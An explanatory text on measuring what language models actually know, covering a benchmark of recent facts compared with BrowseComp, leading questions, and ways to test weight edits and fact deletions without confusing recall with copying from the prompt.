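The researchers wrote 335 new questions that models were unlikely to answer from memory, because each depended on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions were probably not much harder than BrowseComp's, because people using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

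MiniMax M2.5 scored 28% with search, at least 14 times its score without it. A right answer on the new benchmark is therefore much better evidence that the agent found the answer by searching. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five other models on the new questions. The two rankings still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, so BrowseComp scores still have some use in predicting how agents handle recent facts.

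### Leading questions, edits and deletions

The question "Lyon is in France, isn't it?" contains the answer and makes agreement more likely. If a model that knows the fact says yes 98% of the time and a model that doesn't know it says yes 60% of the time, a yes is only about 1.6 times as likely from the model that knows. An evaluator could also ask whether Lyon is in Peru. If the model says yes to both questions, its answers are no evidence that it knows where Lyon is.

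The same problem affects tests of edits to a model's weights. Suppose a researcher edits the weights to make the model place Lyon in Peru. If the test prompt mentions Peru, the model's answer may come from the prompt rather than the edit. Running the same prompt on the unedited model would show how often this happens. The edited model should also answer "Peru" to several differently worded prompts that don't mention the country.

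An edit can affect other answers too, and a test may miss this if its prompts never mention the edited subject. Tests with CounterFact+, a 2023 benchmark, showed that mentioning the subject can change an edited model's answers to unrelated questions. A researcher who has edited a model to place Lyon in Peru can check for this with a prompt such as "Lyon has a large park. Kyoto is in the country of". If the model now answers "Peru", it can't have copied the word, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Adding "Peru" to the prompt would make it hard to tell this side effect from copying.

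After a researcher tries to remove the link between Lyon and France, a model can give the right answer to a prompt that mentions France even if the deletion worked. It can also get the bare prompt wrong because the fact is still stored but hard to recall, so neither result is enough to judge the deletion. A more searching test, based on the passages in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, would have the model read text about Lyon that leaves out the country and then try to name it, with and without thinking. A comparison model that has never learned the fact would show how often the passage alone leads to the right answer.

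### Using the prompt well is a different skill

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model recalls a fact or copies it from the prompt, because users want it to use the text they give it. If a company's assistant always has a document to consult, its accuracy with documents is what matters, and a model that has stored none of the facts may still be the best choice.

But such a score is evidence that the model can read the answer in a document, not that it knows the answer without one. To predict how the model will answer when the document is missing, out of date or wrong, we need to know what the model knows. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues that stored facts also matter for speed, fluent writing and combining information from different contexts, even when a model can search.

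A right answer also isn't enough to show that the model read the documents well, so the evaluator should swap countries between cities in the documents, as in the earlier tests of stated links. The evaluator should also test the whole system on facts newer than the model's training data, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, because otherwise the model can make up for poor reading by answering from memory.

Guesses based on names could similarly be counted as knowledge, but the knowledge is about names, not about the actor. A model that associates "Ceccaldi" with Italy has learned something true about names, and using it is sensible when nothing better is available. However, the model would give the same answer for any French person called Ceccaldi.
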